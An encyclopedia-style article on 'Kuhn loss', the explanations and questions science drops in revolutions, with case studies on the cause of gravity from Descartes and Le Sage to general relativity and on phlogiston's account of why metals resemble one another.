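# Kuhn loss: explanations and questions dropped in scientific revolutions

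## What Kuhn claimed is lost in a scientific revolution

Eighteenth-century chemists explained why metals resemble one another by saying that every metal contains the same substance, phlogiston. The chemistry that replaced theirs dropped phlogiston and, with it, this explanation. For much of the nineteenth century, chemists did not regard the loss as a fault in the new chemistry.

Philosophers of science use the term "Kuhn loss" for a success or a legitimate question of an older way of doing science that does not carry over to the one that replaces it. The term is named after Thomas Kuhn (1922–1996), an American physicist who became a historian and philosopher of science. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn (1962) used such cases to attack the belief that scientific knowledge only accumulates. He still held that science makes progress, and much of the later argument about Kuhn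 loss concerns whether he could hold both positions at once.

### Paradigms, puzzles and revolutions

A paradigm here means the theories, methods, standards and model solutions that a scientific community shares and from which its members learn which problems are worth solving. Normal science is research that takes a paradigm for granted. Kuhn called its problems puzzles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, the word is meant to bring crosswords and chess problems to mind: the solver knows roughly what methods will work, expects a reasonable chance of success, and thinks success depends mainly on his or her own ability. As scientists solve puzzles, normal science accumulates results.

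Kuhn called results that do not fit a paradigm anomalies. Scientists ignore most of them or explain them away, but if enough troublesome ones accumulate, the community loses confidence in its paradigm and some members look for another. A scientific revolution is the replacement of one paradigm, in whole or in part, by another that is incompatible with it. A revolution can be limited to one community. The discovery of X-rays overturned a paradigm for physicists who studied radiation or worked with cathode-ray tubes, but astronomers could simply add X-rays to what they already knew. Any loss that follows from a revolution is therefore also a loss to a particular community.

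Kuhn also held that the paradigms before and after a revolution are often incommensurable, meaning that they lack a common measure, in concepts or standards, for comparing them point by point. The standards matter more than the concepts for the history of lost explanations. If two schools disagree about what counts as a problem or a solution, each will find that its own paradigm does fairly well by its own criteria and the rival falls short.

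### The claim in Kuhn's texts

The idea of Kuhn loss slightly predates *Structure*, the book that made it famous. Vihalemm (2000), in *The Kuhn-loss Thesis and the Case of Phlogiston Theory*, cites page 184 of Kuhn's 1961 paper on measurement and three passages in *Structure*. Kuhn makes the main argument in the book's ninth chapter, where he writes that successive paradigms differ in what they imply about the contents and behaviour of the world, and also in the methods, range of problems and standards of solution that a community accepts. After a revolution, "Some old problems may be relegated to another science or declared entirely 'unscientific.'" Other problems, once trivial or unheard of, may become models of significant achievement.

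One of Kuhn's examples is the ether. James Clerk Maxwell and other nineteenth-century physicists who took light to be a wave were sure that it needed a material medium to travel in, and many of the ablest among them worked on the standard problem of designing a mechanical model of that medium. Maxwell's electromagnetic theory of light gave no account of the medium and made one harder to supply, so many physicists at first rejected it. But they found the theory hard to do without, and as it became their paradigm they changed their minds about what a theory of light had to provide. By the early decades of the twentieth century they had stopped designing ethers and saw nothing unscientific in speaking of an electrical "displacement" without specifying what was displaced. Kuhn gave a similar account of the search for the cause of gravity after Newton and of the qualities of chemical substances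 after Lavoisier.

Kuhn concluded from these examples that no paradigm solves all the problems it defines, and that no two paradigms leave the same problems unsolved. Scientists choosing between paradigms must therefore ask, "Which problems is it more significant to have solved?" Normal science has no procedure for answering it, because its procedures come from a paradigm and the choice of paradigm is in dispute. Kuhn thought people answer the question by appealing to values from outside normal science.

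Kuhn later put a limit on what can be lost in a revolution. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that a new theory must keep nearly all of its predecessor's power to solve quantitative problems but may lose some power to explain things qualitatively. The encyclopedia cites page 20 of Kuhn's contribution to *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970), edited by Lakatos and Musgrave. A page that early suggests Kuhn's opening paper rather than the reply to his critics at the end of the volume. Lakatos and Musgrave explain in their preface that they printed the opening paper essentially as Kuhn first read it at a London colloquium in 1965, whereas he finished the reply in 1969. If the page number is a safe guide, Kuhn set the limit within three years of publishing *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, and not in response to the published criticisms.

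The limit also makes the claim easier to test. A single clear case of a successful quantitative result being lost in a revolution would count against it, or at least against reading "nearly all" as "all". The discussion of kinds of loss below includes two possible cases from physics.

### Why loss tells against pure accumulation

Kuhn thought it logically possible for science to grow without losing anything. A new theory might deal only with phenomena not observed before. Or it might tie existing theories together at a higher level, as the theory of energy conservation now links dynamics, chemistry, electricity and the theory of heat. If science always grew in these ways, new knowledge would replace ignorance rather than other knowledge.

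Kuhn thought that a new theory seldom leaves older ones intact, and he argued for this from the circumstances in which scientists invent theories. They have little motive to invent one for phenomena that the paradigm already explains well, and when they understand the general nature of a phenomenon but not its details, they extend the paradigm. New theories therefore arise mainly in response to stubborn anomalies. A theory that resolves an anomaly must somewhere predict something different from what the old theory predicted, which it could not do if the two were logically compatible. Scientists who accept the new theory must therefore give up at least part of the old one. Kuhn argued that even energy conservation fits this pattern, since it emerged from a conflict between Newtonian dynamics and some consequences of the caloric theory, which treated heat as a substance, and became part of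 science only after physicists had rejected the caloric theory.

Defenders of accumulation can reply, as Kuhn himself explained, that the old theory survives as a special case of the new. If statements E₁, E₂, … Eₙ together express the laws of relativity, then adding the condition that speeds are small compared with the speed of light, (v/c)² ≪ 1, lets one derive statements N₁, N₂, … Nₘ with the same form as Newton's laws of motion and gravity. On this view, the only claims refuted were some careless ones about very high speeds, and not Newton's physics itself.

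Kuhn made two replies. First, restricting a theory to what past tests have confirmed would protect it, but would also protect the phlogiston theory and every other theory ever applied successfully. Scientists who accepted the restriction could not rely on a theory in any new area or at any new degree of precision, so research would stop. Second, the symbols in the derived statements, N₁ to Nₘ, still stand for Einstein's space, time and mass. Newtonian mass is conserved, whereas Einsteinian mass can turn into energy. The derived statements are therefore not Newton's laws, though they do explain why Newton's laws worked so well.

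The second reply matters less to the question of loss than the space Kuhn gave it suggests. An engineer who computes the load on a bridge with Newton's equations has lost nothing through Einstein's revolution, whatever the word "mass" now means. Koertge (1970), in *Inter-Theoretic Criticism and the Growth of Science*, went further and denied that conceptual differences had ever hindered scientists in practice. She pointed out that popular textbooks in England and France competently compared the phlogiston and oxygen theories while the dispute was still going on. But she granted that scientists have disagreed about which problems are important and about rules of evidence, which leaves room for Kuhn loss. Even if rival theories can be translated into each other, chemists still lost their explanation of why metals are alike.

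Kuhn denied that scientific standards improve over time in such a way that the questions scientists drop were never worth asking, even if theories themselves do not accumulate. He pointed to dropped questions that scientists later took up again and answered. Twentieth-century chemists went back to explaining the colour and other qualities of the substances in their laboratories, with great success, after their nineteenth-century predecessors had stopped requiring such explanations. Einstein explained gravitational attraction after physicists had long treated it as a basic property of matter. If a question can return and be answered, it was not illegitimate in itself when scientists set it aside, and the change of standards that removed it was "neither a decline nor a raising of standards". This argument covers only the questions that did return, and it leaves open how many of the others deserved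 to be dropped.

Kuhn nevertheless called himself a convinced believer in scientific progress. In the postscript to the 1970 second edition of *Structure*, he imagined an evolutionary tree of the sciences. He thought that anyone who traced a line from the trunk to the tip of a branch could tell later theories from earlier ones by the accuracy of their predictions, especially quantitative ones, the balance between esoteric and everyday subjects, and the number of different problems solved. He therefore saw a direction in scientific development, but he refused to say that later theories come closer to the truth. He remarked that Einstein's general relativity is in some important respects closer to Aristotle's physics than either is to Newton's.

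On Kuhn's account, loss is compatible with progress because the gains outweigh the losses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, scientists have no motive to adopt a new paradigm unless it solves most of the anomalies that caused the crisis and keeps much of the old paradigm's problem-solving power. The puzzles solved therefore exceed those lost in number and significance. The appeal to significance is the weak point, because weighing gains against losses requires a way to decide which problems matter more, and Kuhn had argued that nothing within normal science determines this.

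### Lost answers and dropped questions

Kuhn's examples illustrate more than one kind of loss. Paul Hoyningen-Huene, whose exposition of Kuhn is called authoritative in Hartmann's *On correspondence* (2002), listed several: scientists become unable to explain phenomena they still accept as real; they lose problems; their field narrows; and they grow more specialized and find it harder to talk to outsiders. The first two need separate names. A lost answer is an accepted explanation or result that scientists give up when nothing replaces it at the time. A dropped question is one that researchers under the new paradigm no longer feel obliged to answer, whether or not it had been answered.

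The metals are a case of both, since chemists gave up an explanation and then stopped asking for one. Saunders (1993), in *To What Physics Corresponds*, objected to counting the ether as a Kuhn loss because no mechanical model of it had ever accounted for Maxwell's theory in empty space. The objection is right that physicists lost no answer, but they did stop pursuing a problem that many of them had considered pressing, so the ether is a dropped question. Whether dropping it was a loss depends on whether the question rested on a false assumption.

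A lost answer is easier to notice when the question remains, because critics can point to the gap. When the question is dropped too, researchers trained in the new paradigm see no gap, because their standards don't require an answer.

In *Kuhn Losses Regained*, Midwinter and Janssen (2012) sorted losses differently, by the kind of success lost. Two of their examples come from the old quantum theory, the provisional physics of the atom that quantum mechanics replaced in 1925–26.

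- A new theory may fit the data less well, as when the old quantum theory put an optical effect at frequencies where experimenters did not find it, although classical physics had put it in the right place.
- A new theory may lack a feature that made the old one attractive on theoretical grounds, such as a constant in the theory of electric susceptibilities (the response of matter to an electric field) that came out the same in classical physics for almost any model of the molecule.
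- A new theory may exclude a type of explanation that scientists used to accept, which is what happened in most of Kuhn's own examples.

The first two losses are quantitative, so they do not fit well with Kuhn's statement that a new theory keeps nearly all of its predecessor's quantitative power. Both turned out to be temporary, though, and in the meantime physicists made large quantitative gains in explaining atomic spectra.

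Veli Verronen objected in 1992 that phlogiston, the most vivid of Kuhn's examples, may never have been a paradigm in the strict sense and so cannot show what happens when one paradigm replaces another. Vihalemm agreed that losses do not mark changes of paradigm within mature science. He thought they occur when a field passes from speculative natural philosophy to science proper, though he defended the phlogiston theory itself as scientific. But classical physics around 1910 was a mature science, and physicists who moved from it to the old quantum theory lost results that they later wanted back. The objection may hold for some of Kuhn's examples from chemistry, but it fails as a general rule.

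### Revolutions that divide a field

In his later work Kuhn largely stopped speaking of paradigms and wrote about vocabularies. He held that the members of a scientific specialty share terms that sort the world into kinds, and that a revolution changes how those terms divide things up. He had long compared a revolution to a mutation, but he came to think the formation of new species was a better parallel. He now described one field dividing into two, each with its own terms and problems, instead of one paradigm driving out another. He was still working on a book about this when he died, and editors published the incomplete text in 2022.

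The revision matters for Kuhn loss because a question that disappears from one branch may survive in the other. *Structure* had already noted that scientists may hand an old problem to another science. In that case the question has moved, and only the members of one specialty have lost it. Under the old quantum theory, for example, atomic physicists concentrated on spectra and paid little attention to susceptibilities. John Van Vleck, the American physicist who later supervised Kuhn's doctorate, took up susceptibilities in the later 1920s. Midwinter and Janssen relate that his 1932 book on the subject helped to create a new specialty, solid-state physics, and became one of its classics.

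A question can survive in a sister specialty only if that specialty has the concepts needed to state it and someone there works on it. If the concepts belonged to the old vocabulary and neither branch kept them, nobody in either branch can ask the question in its old form, though they may ask something close to it. A subject can also belong to a neighbouring field in name while no one there pursues it. Even a question under active study in a neighbouring field can be lost in practice to those who would once have used the answer, because specialists find it hard to follow one another. Hoyningen-Huene includes the difficulty of talking to outsiders in his list of losses for that reason. A historian who wants to show that a revolution destroyed a question must therefore search the neighbouring fields as well as the successor.

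### Who named it

Kuhn described the phenomenon but did not call it "Kuhn loss". The phrase most likely comes from Heinz Post, a philosopher of science in London, who opposed the idea. In a 1971 article, *Correspondence, Invariance and Heuristics*, Post defended the principle that an acceptable new theory must account for the well-confirmed part of its predecessor. Hartmann calls this position the thesis of "zero Kuhn-losses", and Saunders, discussing the same article, writes of "what Post calls 'Kuhn-losses'".

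That makes Post an early user of the phrase but does not prove he coined it in 1971. Koertge mentions that Post had read a paper with the same title to the British Society for the Philosophy of Science in April 1965. That paper could contain an earlier use, and so could Koertge's 1969 London doctoral thesis, *A Study of the Relations Between Scientific Theories*, which tested Post's principle and which his article cites. It is safe to conclude that the term was in circulation by 1971 and came from the circle of people who thought such losses rare or unimportant.

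### Do textbooks hide losses?

Kuhn used textbooks to explain why scientists do not know what their field has lost in past revolutions. Students learn the current paradigm from textbooks, which therefore have to be rewritten after each revolution. He claimed that the new versions "inevitably disguise" what the revolution did and even the fact that there was one. They present the problems that the current theory solves as if earlier scientists had been working towards them all along, and they leave out explanations that the field once had and gave up.

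Van Vleck's 1932 book counts against this claim. An entire chapter covers the old quantum theory's troubles with susceptibilities, including the loss of the classical constant and its return in quantum mechanics. Midwinter and Janssen conclude that Kuhn's "inevitably" is too strong. They also argue that much of the continuity readers find in Van Vleck's books was real. The same mathematical techniques worked so well before and after the revolution that Van Vleck could still use his book on the old theory for almost two-thirds of a semester of his quantum mechanics course in 1930–31.

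The counterexample has limits. Both of Van Vleck's books were monographs that saw some classroom use, so they count as textbooks only in a loose sense. In the 1932 chapter, he left out that there was no clear experimental evidence against the old theory's values in the early 1920s, which made the theory's failure look plainer than it had been at the time. He opened the chapter by apologizing that it might seem like "unburying the dead". When he began to revise the book late in life, he cut the chapter to four typewritten pages because he thought it had only historical value. The new edition never appeared. Midwinter and Janssen suggest a weaker version of Kuhn's thesis, in which textbooks lose their record of past losses gradually, over several editions.

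Van Vleck's earlier book, published in 1926, suggests that he discussed losses only after physicists had repaired them, though two books by one author are a small sample. By 1926 another physicist had repaired the old quantum theory's loss concerning the optical effect, and Van Vleck discussed it prominently because the repair showed the strength of the method he was teaching. He did not mention the loss concerning susceptibilities, which was still unrepaired, although he had touched on the relevant paper in an essay as a graduate student in 1921. Six years after the 1926 book, when that loss had been repaired too, he gave it a chapter.

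## The cause of gravity after Newton

When Isaac Newton published the *Principia* in 1687, most natural philosophers on the Continent held that one body can move another only by touching it. They had adopted this standard to get rid of Aristotelian explanations, such as that a stone falls because its nature drives it towards the centre of the universe. By the later seventeenth century, that seemed only to restate the fact that stones fall. Kuhn illustrates the change with Molière's comic doctor, who explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. Acceptable explanations now referred only to the size, shape, position and motion of small particles, so many scientists preferred to say that round opium particles soothed the nerves they moved around.

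The opium story was no better supported than the doctor's, but elsewhere the standard led to good physics. If particles act on one another only by contact, collisions become an important subject. Descartes asked how collisions change motion, Huygens, Wren and Wallis took the problem further, and Newton built their results into his laws of motion. Newton's critics were therefore judging him by a standard that had helped to produce his own mechanics.

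### Vortices

René Descartes published the leading contact theory of gravity in 1644. He held that matter fills all of space, so a moving body must push other matter round in a circuit. In his theory, a vortex, or whirlpool, of fine matter carries the planets round the Sun, and a smaller one surrounds the Earth. The fine matter near the Earth moves fast and tends to fly outwards. Since there is no empty space, coarser bodies must move inwards to take its place, and this inward push is their weight.

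The theory had an obvious fault, because matter turning about an axis pushes bodies towards that axis, so a stone away from the equator should not fall towards the Earth's centre. To fix this, the Dutch mathematician and astronomer Christiaan Huygens supposed that the fine matter circles the Earth in every direction at once. He presented this account of weight in Paris in 1669 and published it in 1690. To show the inward push, he put bits of sealing wax in a round vessel of water, spun the vessel and then stopped it. The water kept turning, but friction with the bottom slowed the wax, which moved to the middle.

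Huygens also calculated how fast the fine matter must move. Matter circling at speed v and radius R has an outward tendency of v²/R, which must equal the acceleration g of a falling body. At the Earth's surface, v = √(gR) is about 7.9 kilometres per second, or 17 times the speed of a point on the equator.

Newton used Kepler's laws to argue against planetary vortices. A planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, and in a vortex that carried it this way, revolution times would grow as the square of the distance from the Sun. But from planet to planet, the times grow only as the 3/2 power of the distance, so the same fluid cannot produce both patterns. Comets were another problem, because they cross the solar system in all directions, through regions where a vortex should sweep them along with the planets.

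Kuhn holds that scientists lost an achieved solution as well as a permissible question when they adopted Newton's physics. If he means an explanation of weight, he overrates the vortex theory, which never agreed with the observed motions of the planets. A better example of a lost solution is the theory's explanation of why all the planets go round the Sun in the same direction and nearly in one plane, as bodies in a whirlpool would. Newton's laws allow orbits in any direction, and he attributed the arrangement to God's design. Kant in 1755 and Laplace in 1796 supplied a new explanation by proposing that the planets formed from a rotating cloud, without returning to Descartes's account of gravity.

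### The charge of hidden qualities

Huygens accepted that the planets' gravity towards the Sun weakens as the square of the distance, but not that every particle of matter attracts every other. In 1690 he told Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz that the principle of attraction seemed absurd to him. Leibniz agreed, and in his exchange with Newton's ally Samuel Clarke in 1715–16 he argued that a body could attract another across empty space only by a perpetual miracle. He thought that anyone who called such attraction natural was bringing back the hidden or "occult" qualities of the scholastics.

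Kuhn agrees with the critics that gravity, as an innate attraction, was an occult quality in the same sense as the scholastics' tendency to fall. He is right if the test is whether anyone had reduced it to the motion of particles. But gravity was far more useful for calculation. The Moon is about 60 Earth radii away, so by the inverse-square law its acceleration towards the Earth should be 1/3600 that of a stone near the ground. The stone falls about 4.9 metres in a second, so the Moon should fall that far from a straight line in a minute, which it does. Nobody could calculate anything about one substance from the sleep-inducing power of another. Newton made a similar defence in his *Opticks*, arguing that deriving general principles of motion from phenomena was a great step even if their causes remained unknown.

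### Newton and the Newtonians

Newton did not hold the view that his critics attacked. In January 1693 he asked the theologian Richard Bentley not to attribute to him the notion that gravity was essential to matter, because he did not claim to know its cause. In February he added that it was a great absurdity to suppose that one body could act on another through a vacuum with nothing to convey the action. He wrote that some agent must cause gravity according to constant laws, but he left his readers to consider whether that agent was material or immaterial.

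Newton's best-known statement on the cause of gravity is in the General Scholium, an essay he added to the second edition of the *Principia* in 1713. He wrote that he had not been able to discover the cause from phenomena and would not invent hypotheses about it. For him, it was enough that gravity exists and acts according to the laws he had set out. But he did say that any cause must penetrate to the centres of the Sun and planets without losing strength, and must act in proportion to the quantity of matter in a body. Mechanical causes usually act in proportion to the surfaces of particles, so the second condition was an argument against most contact theories.

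Newton nevertheless tried out a material cause. In a query added to the 1717 edition of the *Opticks*, he suggested an elastic ether, thinner inside dense bodies than in the space around them, which would press bodies towards one another. He said he added the query to show that he did not consider gravity an essential property of bodies. But he explained the ether's elasticity by supposing that its particles might tend to move away from one another. If they do this without touching, the explanation replaces attraction across large distances with repulsion across small ones.

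Some of Newton's followers were less careful than he was. In his preface to the second edition of the Principia, its editor, Roger Cotes, placed gravity among the primary qualities of bodies, alongside extension, mobility and impenetrability. Many later readers took this doctrine of innate attraction for Newton's own. The physicists who eventually stopped asking for the cause of gravity claimed to follow Newton, although he had stated a different opinion.

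### Corpuscles and shadows

The most developed contact theory after Newton did not use vortices. Nicolas Fatio de Duillier, a Swiss mathematician and friend of Newton, described it to Huygens in 1690. Newton wrote in his own copy of the *Principia* that it was the only hypothesis that could explain gravity mechanically, although an acquaintance recorded that Newton and Edmond Halley laughed at it. Fatio never managed to publish his treatise, and a complete text appeared only in 1929. Georges-Louis Le Sage of Geneva worked out much the same theory in the 1740s and spent the rest of his life on it.

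Le Sage supposed that tiny corpuscles stream through space at great speed from every direction. They strike a lone body equally on all sides, so it stays where it is. When two bodies are near each other, each blocks some of the corpuscles that would have struck the other. Each body is then struck less on the side facing its neighbour, and the extra blows on the far side push the two together as if they attracted each other.

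The inverse-square law follows from the size of the shadow. Seen from one body, a second body with cross-section b at a large distance r covers a fraction b/4πr² of the sky. The push missing from that direction is proportional to this fraction and to the first body's cross-section, a, so the force varies as ab/r².

This gives a force that depends on area, whereas gravity depends on mass. Le Sage therefore supposed that matter is almost entirely empty. If a body's atoms are tiny compared with the gaps between them, nearly all the corpuscles pass straight through, and atoms deep inside stop as many as atoms on the surface. The blocking area then grows with the number of atoms, and so with the mass. James Clerk Maxwell, reviewing the theory in the article "Atom" for the ninth edition of the Encyclopædia Britannica (1875), pointed out how empty matter would have to be. During a lunar eclipse,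 the Earth stands between the Sun and the Moon and should block part of the stream. Yet the combined effect of the Sun and the Earth on the Moon is not noticeably different from that at other full moons, so even bodies of that size can stop only a very small share of the corpuscles.

The theory also requires corpuscles to lose speed or stick when they hit a body, and this requirement caused the most trouble. If they bounced off without losing speed, those that rebounded would exactly replace those that the body had blocked, and there would be no shadow. But if they lose speed or stick, each collision leaves behind energy that has to go somewhere.

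### Heat and drag

Maxwell estimated the energy that the corpuscles would bring to a one-pound ball each second, which is roughly the force they exert multiplied by their speed. They must travel far faster than any planet, since otherwise they would noticeably slow the planets down. For the force that holds down one pound, Maxwell put the energy at thousands of millions of foot-pounds per second at the least. But the ball's weight is only a small difference between the blows from above and the blows from below, so the total is much larger, at least millions of millions of foot-pounds per second, or more than a trillion watts. If any appreciable fraction of this energy turned into heat, the ball and the whole material universe would be white-hot within seconds.

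William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, had proposed as a solution that the corpuscles might carry the energy off again as vibration or rotation. Maxwell objected that bodies under such a bombardment should warm up until their molecules have the same average energy as the corpuscles, and he calculated that the corpuscles' energy must be enormous.

In 1908 the French mathematician Henri Poincaré combined the problems of heat and drag. If S is the total surface of the molecules in a body, v the speed of the corpuscles and ρ the density of the medium they form, the pull between two such bodies varies as S²ρv², the drag on a body moving through the medium as Sρv, and the heat produced as Sρv³. When the pull is held at its observed value, the drag varies as 1/(Sv) and the heat as v/S, so faster corpuscles reduce the drag but increase the heat.

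A larger total molecular surface, S, would reduce both the drag and the heating, but observation limits S. Laplace had shown that gravity loses at most one part in ten million of its strength in passing through the Earth, and Poincaré inferred that the total surface of the Earth's molecules is at most a ten-millionth of the globe's surface. Astronomers detect no drag on the planets, so the corpuscles would have to move at least 2.4 × 10¹⁸ times as fast as light to keep it low enough. Le Sage had settled on 10⁵ times. At the higher speed, the corpuscles' impacts would heat the Earth by 10²⁶ degrees every second.

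Other versions failed in much the same way. In 1900 the Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz replaced the corpuscles with electromagnetic waves, but he gave the idea up after finding that the waves would produce an attraction only if matter kept absorbing their energy. By the early twentieth century physicists had good reasons to reject the shadow theory, but most earlier physicists had stopped looking for a cause of gravity long before anyone did these calculations.

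### How the question lost its standing

Kuhn notes that Newton's physics took more than half a century to gain general acceptance, particularly on the Continent. As late as 1740 the Paris Academy included an essay based on vortices among the winners of its prize for a theory of the tides. Opinion changed mainly because of successful calculations in which the cause of gravity played no part. In 1747 the French mathematician Alexis Clairaut found that Newton's law seemed to produce only half of the observed rotation of the Moon's orbit, and he proposed adding a term to the law. Two years later, his more exact calculation removed the discrepancy. Astronomers could now dispute the form of the law, and settle the dispute, without knowing how one body acts on another. Clairaut then worked out how Jupiter and Saturn would delay Halley's comet and predicted that it would pass closest to the Sun in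 mid-April 1759, give or take a month. It did so on 13 March.

By the middle of the century, according to Kuhn, scientists had almost universally accepted that gravity was innate. They could not do physics without the *Principia* or make it meet the old standard, so they gave up the standard. He calls the result a "reversion (which is not the same as a retrogression)" to a scholastic standard. It was a reversion because scientists again let an explanation end with a basic tendency of matter, as the Aristotelians had.

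Kuhn did not consider it a step backward to accept attraction without a mechanical explanation, because doing so proved useful. By the 1740s, students of electricity could speak of the attractive "virtue" of an electric fluid without inviting ridicule. Once they studied electrical action at a distance, they could recognize that a charged body induces a charge in another without touching it. Earlier experimenters, if they noticed this effect, had attributed it to electrical "atmospheres" or to leakage. Benjamin Franklin needed the idea of induction to explain the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge. Chemists who believed in attractions between particular substances devised new kinds of experiments, and Kuhn considers the later work of Lavoisier and Dalton incomprehensible without their data. These examples support his claim that the new standard was fruitful. They do not show that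 scientists had to stop asking about the cause of gravity to benefit from it, since Newton had used attraction in his calculations while still looking for its cause.

Some people kept looking for the cause of gravity. In 1758 the Academy of Rouen awarded Le Sage part of a prize for an essay that explained both chemical affinity and gravity by bombardment with corpuscles. The mathematician Leonhard Euler rejected action at a distance, but he told Le Sage that he would rather admit ignorance of the cause of gravity than resort to such strange hypotheses. Immanuel Kant thought explanations of this kind were circular. He argued that a corpuscle with any size needs something to hold its parts together, and that bombardment by other corpuscles cannot do this because they would need holding together too.

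Interest revived after 1870, when physicists had learned from the kinetic theory of gases how to calculate with swarms of colliding particles. In his Encyclopædia Britannica article, Maxwell observed that physicists since Newton had slowly come to treat gravitation as "an ultimate fact" that needed no explanation. Yet he listed an explanation of gravitation among the first things to want from a complete theory of matter, and he gave several columns to Le Sage's theory because no other theory of the cause was developed enough to attack or defend.

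Kuhn's statement that the question of gravity's cause was "banished from science" is therefore too strong, since leading physicists could raise it in a standard reference work without embarrassment. But astronomers no longer had to justify ignoring it, which is enough to count it as a dropped question.

### Does general relativity supply the cause?

Kuhn wrote that general relativity "may proudly claim to have solved" the dropped question of what causes gravity. In Einstein's theory, published in 1915, matter and energy curve spacetime, and a body in free fall follows the straightest path available. Gravity is not a force pulling the body off that path. Two travellers who set out due north from different points on the equator start in parallel but meet at the pole because the Earth's surface is curved, though neither turns and nothing pulls them together. Similarly, two stones falling side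 by side towards the Earth draw closer because spacetime is curved.

The motion of slow bodies depends mostly on the curvature of time. A clock near the ground runs slower than one higher up, by about 1.1 parts in 10¹⁶ for each metre of height, and physicists have measured the difference with clocks less than a metre apart. That rate multiplied by the square of the speed of light is 9.8 metres per second squared, the acceleration of a falling stone. In weak fields, the theory also reproduces Newton's inverse-square law.

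General relativity explains several facts that Newton had to leave unexplained. All bodies fall at the same rate because they follow the straightest path through spacetime, and that path doesn't depend on the body, whereas Newton's physics gives no reason why a body's gravitational mass equals its resistance to acceleration. General relativity also removes action across empty space with nothing in between, which Newton told Bentley was absurd. The Sun affects the spacetime around it, each region affects the next, and changes spread at the speed of light. In 2017 detectors registered gravitational waves from two colliding neutron stars less than two seconds before a flash of gamma rays arrived, after both had travelled for roughly 130 million years.

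But why does matter curve spacetime? The theory's central law is Einstein's field equation,

G_μν = (8πG/c⁴) T_μν,

in which the left side describes curvature and T_μν on the right describes the density and flow of energy and momentum. The equation gives the amount of curvature that goes with a given amount of matter. It does not contain a reason why there should be any, and physicists find the constant G by measurement, as they did under Newton's theory. A sceptic can fairly object that one ultimate fact has taken the place of another.

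The objection is right that Einstein's explanation ends in an unexplained law, as every explanation in physics does, but his theory accounts for the equal fall of bodies and for how gravity travels, which Newton's did not. It answers Newton's version of the old question but not Huygens's. Huygens wanted to know which particles push a stone downwards. General relativity has no such particles, and contact itself turned out to need explaining, since physicists now attribute the resistance of solid bodies to electrical forces and quantum effects among their atoms. Huygens's question was therefore dissolved, because it wrongly assumed that contact is basic. Newton had asked Bentley the broader question of what conveys the action from one body to another. That question was legitimate, and physicists had no answer to it for more than two centuries before Einstein.

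Elsewhere in the book Kuhn claims more cautiously that Einstein's explanation returned science to problems and standards more like those of Newton's predecessors "in this particular respect". The history supports this claim better. Some physicists now try to derive Einstein's equation from more fundamental principles. In 1995, for example, the American physicist Ted Jacobson derived it from the laws of heat and an assumption about the entropy of horizons, which are boundaries from beyond which no signal can reach an observer. No experiment has yet confirmed that gravity arises in this way, and physicists who use the equation to study black holes or the expansion of the universe do not need to know whether it does.

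## Phlogiston, Lavoisier and the shared properties of metals

Chemists once had an accepted explanation of why metals are alike, whereas physicists after Newton stopped asking what causes gravity without ever having had an accepted answer. Iron, copper, lead and tin all shine, bend before they break, and conduct heat and electricity well, while their ores are mostly dull, brittle minerals with little in common. For much of the eighteenth century, chemists explained the metals' shared properties by phlogiston, a substance they also used to explain fire.

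The German physician and chemist Georg Ernst Stahl (1659–1734) gave the theory its best-known form. He treated phlogiston as a "principle", an ingredient that gives a characteristic property to the bodies containing it. Wood, charcoal and sulphur burn because they are rich in phlogiston, and burning releases it. Applied to metals, the theory yields a short argument:

1. Every metal is a compound of phlogiston and an earth.
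2. Each metal has its own earth, but the phlogiston is the same in all of them.
3. Compounds owe their properties to their ingredients, so compounds that share an ingredient should share some properties.
4. Metals therefore resemble one another, while their earths and ores, which lack phlogiston, do so much less.

### Turning a calx back into metal

Lead roasted in air turns into a powder, which chemists called a calx. Stahl thought the lead had lost its phlogiston, leaving only its earth. Heating the powder with charcoal restores the lead, and Stahl's explanation was that the charcoal gives its own phlogiston to the earth. Metalworkers regularly lost metal as calx. According to Vihalemm, Stahl's theory implied a remedy, which was to add something rich in phlogiston to the melting pot, and charcoal, oil, resin and fat all worked. Chemists obtained sulphur and phosphorus from their acids by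 the same method. In 1787 Immanuel Kant cited Stahl's work on calxes, alongside Galileo's experiments with rolling balls, as a model of how to question nature.

The theory also led to a successful prediction, which the philosopher and historian of science Hasok Chang recounts in *The Hidden History of Phlogiston*. In the early 1780s the English chemist Joseph Priestley believed that inflammable air, now called hydrogen, was phlogiston itself. If so, the gas should turn a calx into metal without charcoal. In 1783 he used a large lens to focus sunlight on lead calx in a vessel of the gas. The calx seemed to absorb the gas as it turned into lead.

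### Metals as simple substances

A calx weighs more than the metal it came from. A hundred grams of lead, for example, yield about 108 grams of yellow calx. The French chemist Antoine-Laurent Lavoisier explained the difference by saying that a metal takes up oxygen from the air when it is roasted. Charcoal restores the metal by combining with the oxygen to form carbon dioxide gas. In modern notation, the reaction for lead is 2PbO + C → 2Pb + CO₂. Lavoisier could also explain Priestley's result. The hydrogen had combined with oxygen from the calx, so the experiment must have produced water. Priestley had worked over water, so he could not have noticed a small additional amount. When he repeated the experiment over mercury, he found the water.

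This did not settle the matter, because phlogistonists could accept that a metal absorbs something and still hold that it also gives off phlogiston. Henry Cavendish, who had shown by experiment that hydrogen and oxygen produce water, proposed in 1784 that hydrogen was water combined with phlogiston and oxygen was water deprived of it. This let him describe the same reactions Lavoisier did, and he doubted that experiments could decide between the two accounts.

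Stahl had treated metals as compounds and their calxes as simple substances, and Lavoisier reversed this. He called a substance simple if chemists had found no way to break it down. His 1789 textbook listed 33 such substances, 17 of them metals. With metals classed as simple, chemists could no longer explain their similar properties by a shared ingredient, and they had no other kind of explanation to offer.

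This is why Kuhn wrote that the reform deprived chemistry of "some actual and much potential explanatory power". Chemistry lost its existing account of metals and a similar one of acids, along with whatever else chemists might have explained by working out which principles give substances their colour, taste or solidity. Kuhn added that chemists had to change their standards to make up for the loss.

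Blumenthal (2013), in *Kuhn and the Chemical Revolution*, finds no historical evidence for such a change. There is some in Boantza and Gal's *The ‘absolute existence’ of phlogiston*, a study of the theory's last defenders. When the Irish chemist Richard Kirwan pointed to red vapours as a sign of phlogiston in a reaction, Lavoisier's ally Claude-Louis Berthollet replied that no fact showed it was present. Priestley refused to believe that red rust and the black cinder that forms on hot iron were the same substance with different amounts of oxygen, because their properties differed so much. Phlogiston's defenders objected that their opponents treated weight as decisive and smells and colours as irrelevant, though they had no objection to weighing itself. The exchanges show a conflict over standards in the 1780s and 1790s, but they cannot show what chemists expected of a theory fifty years later.

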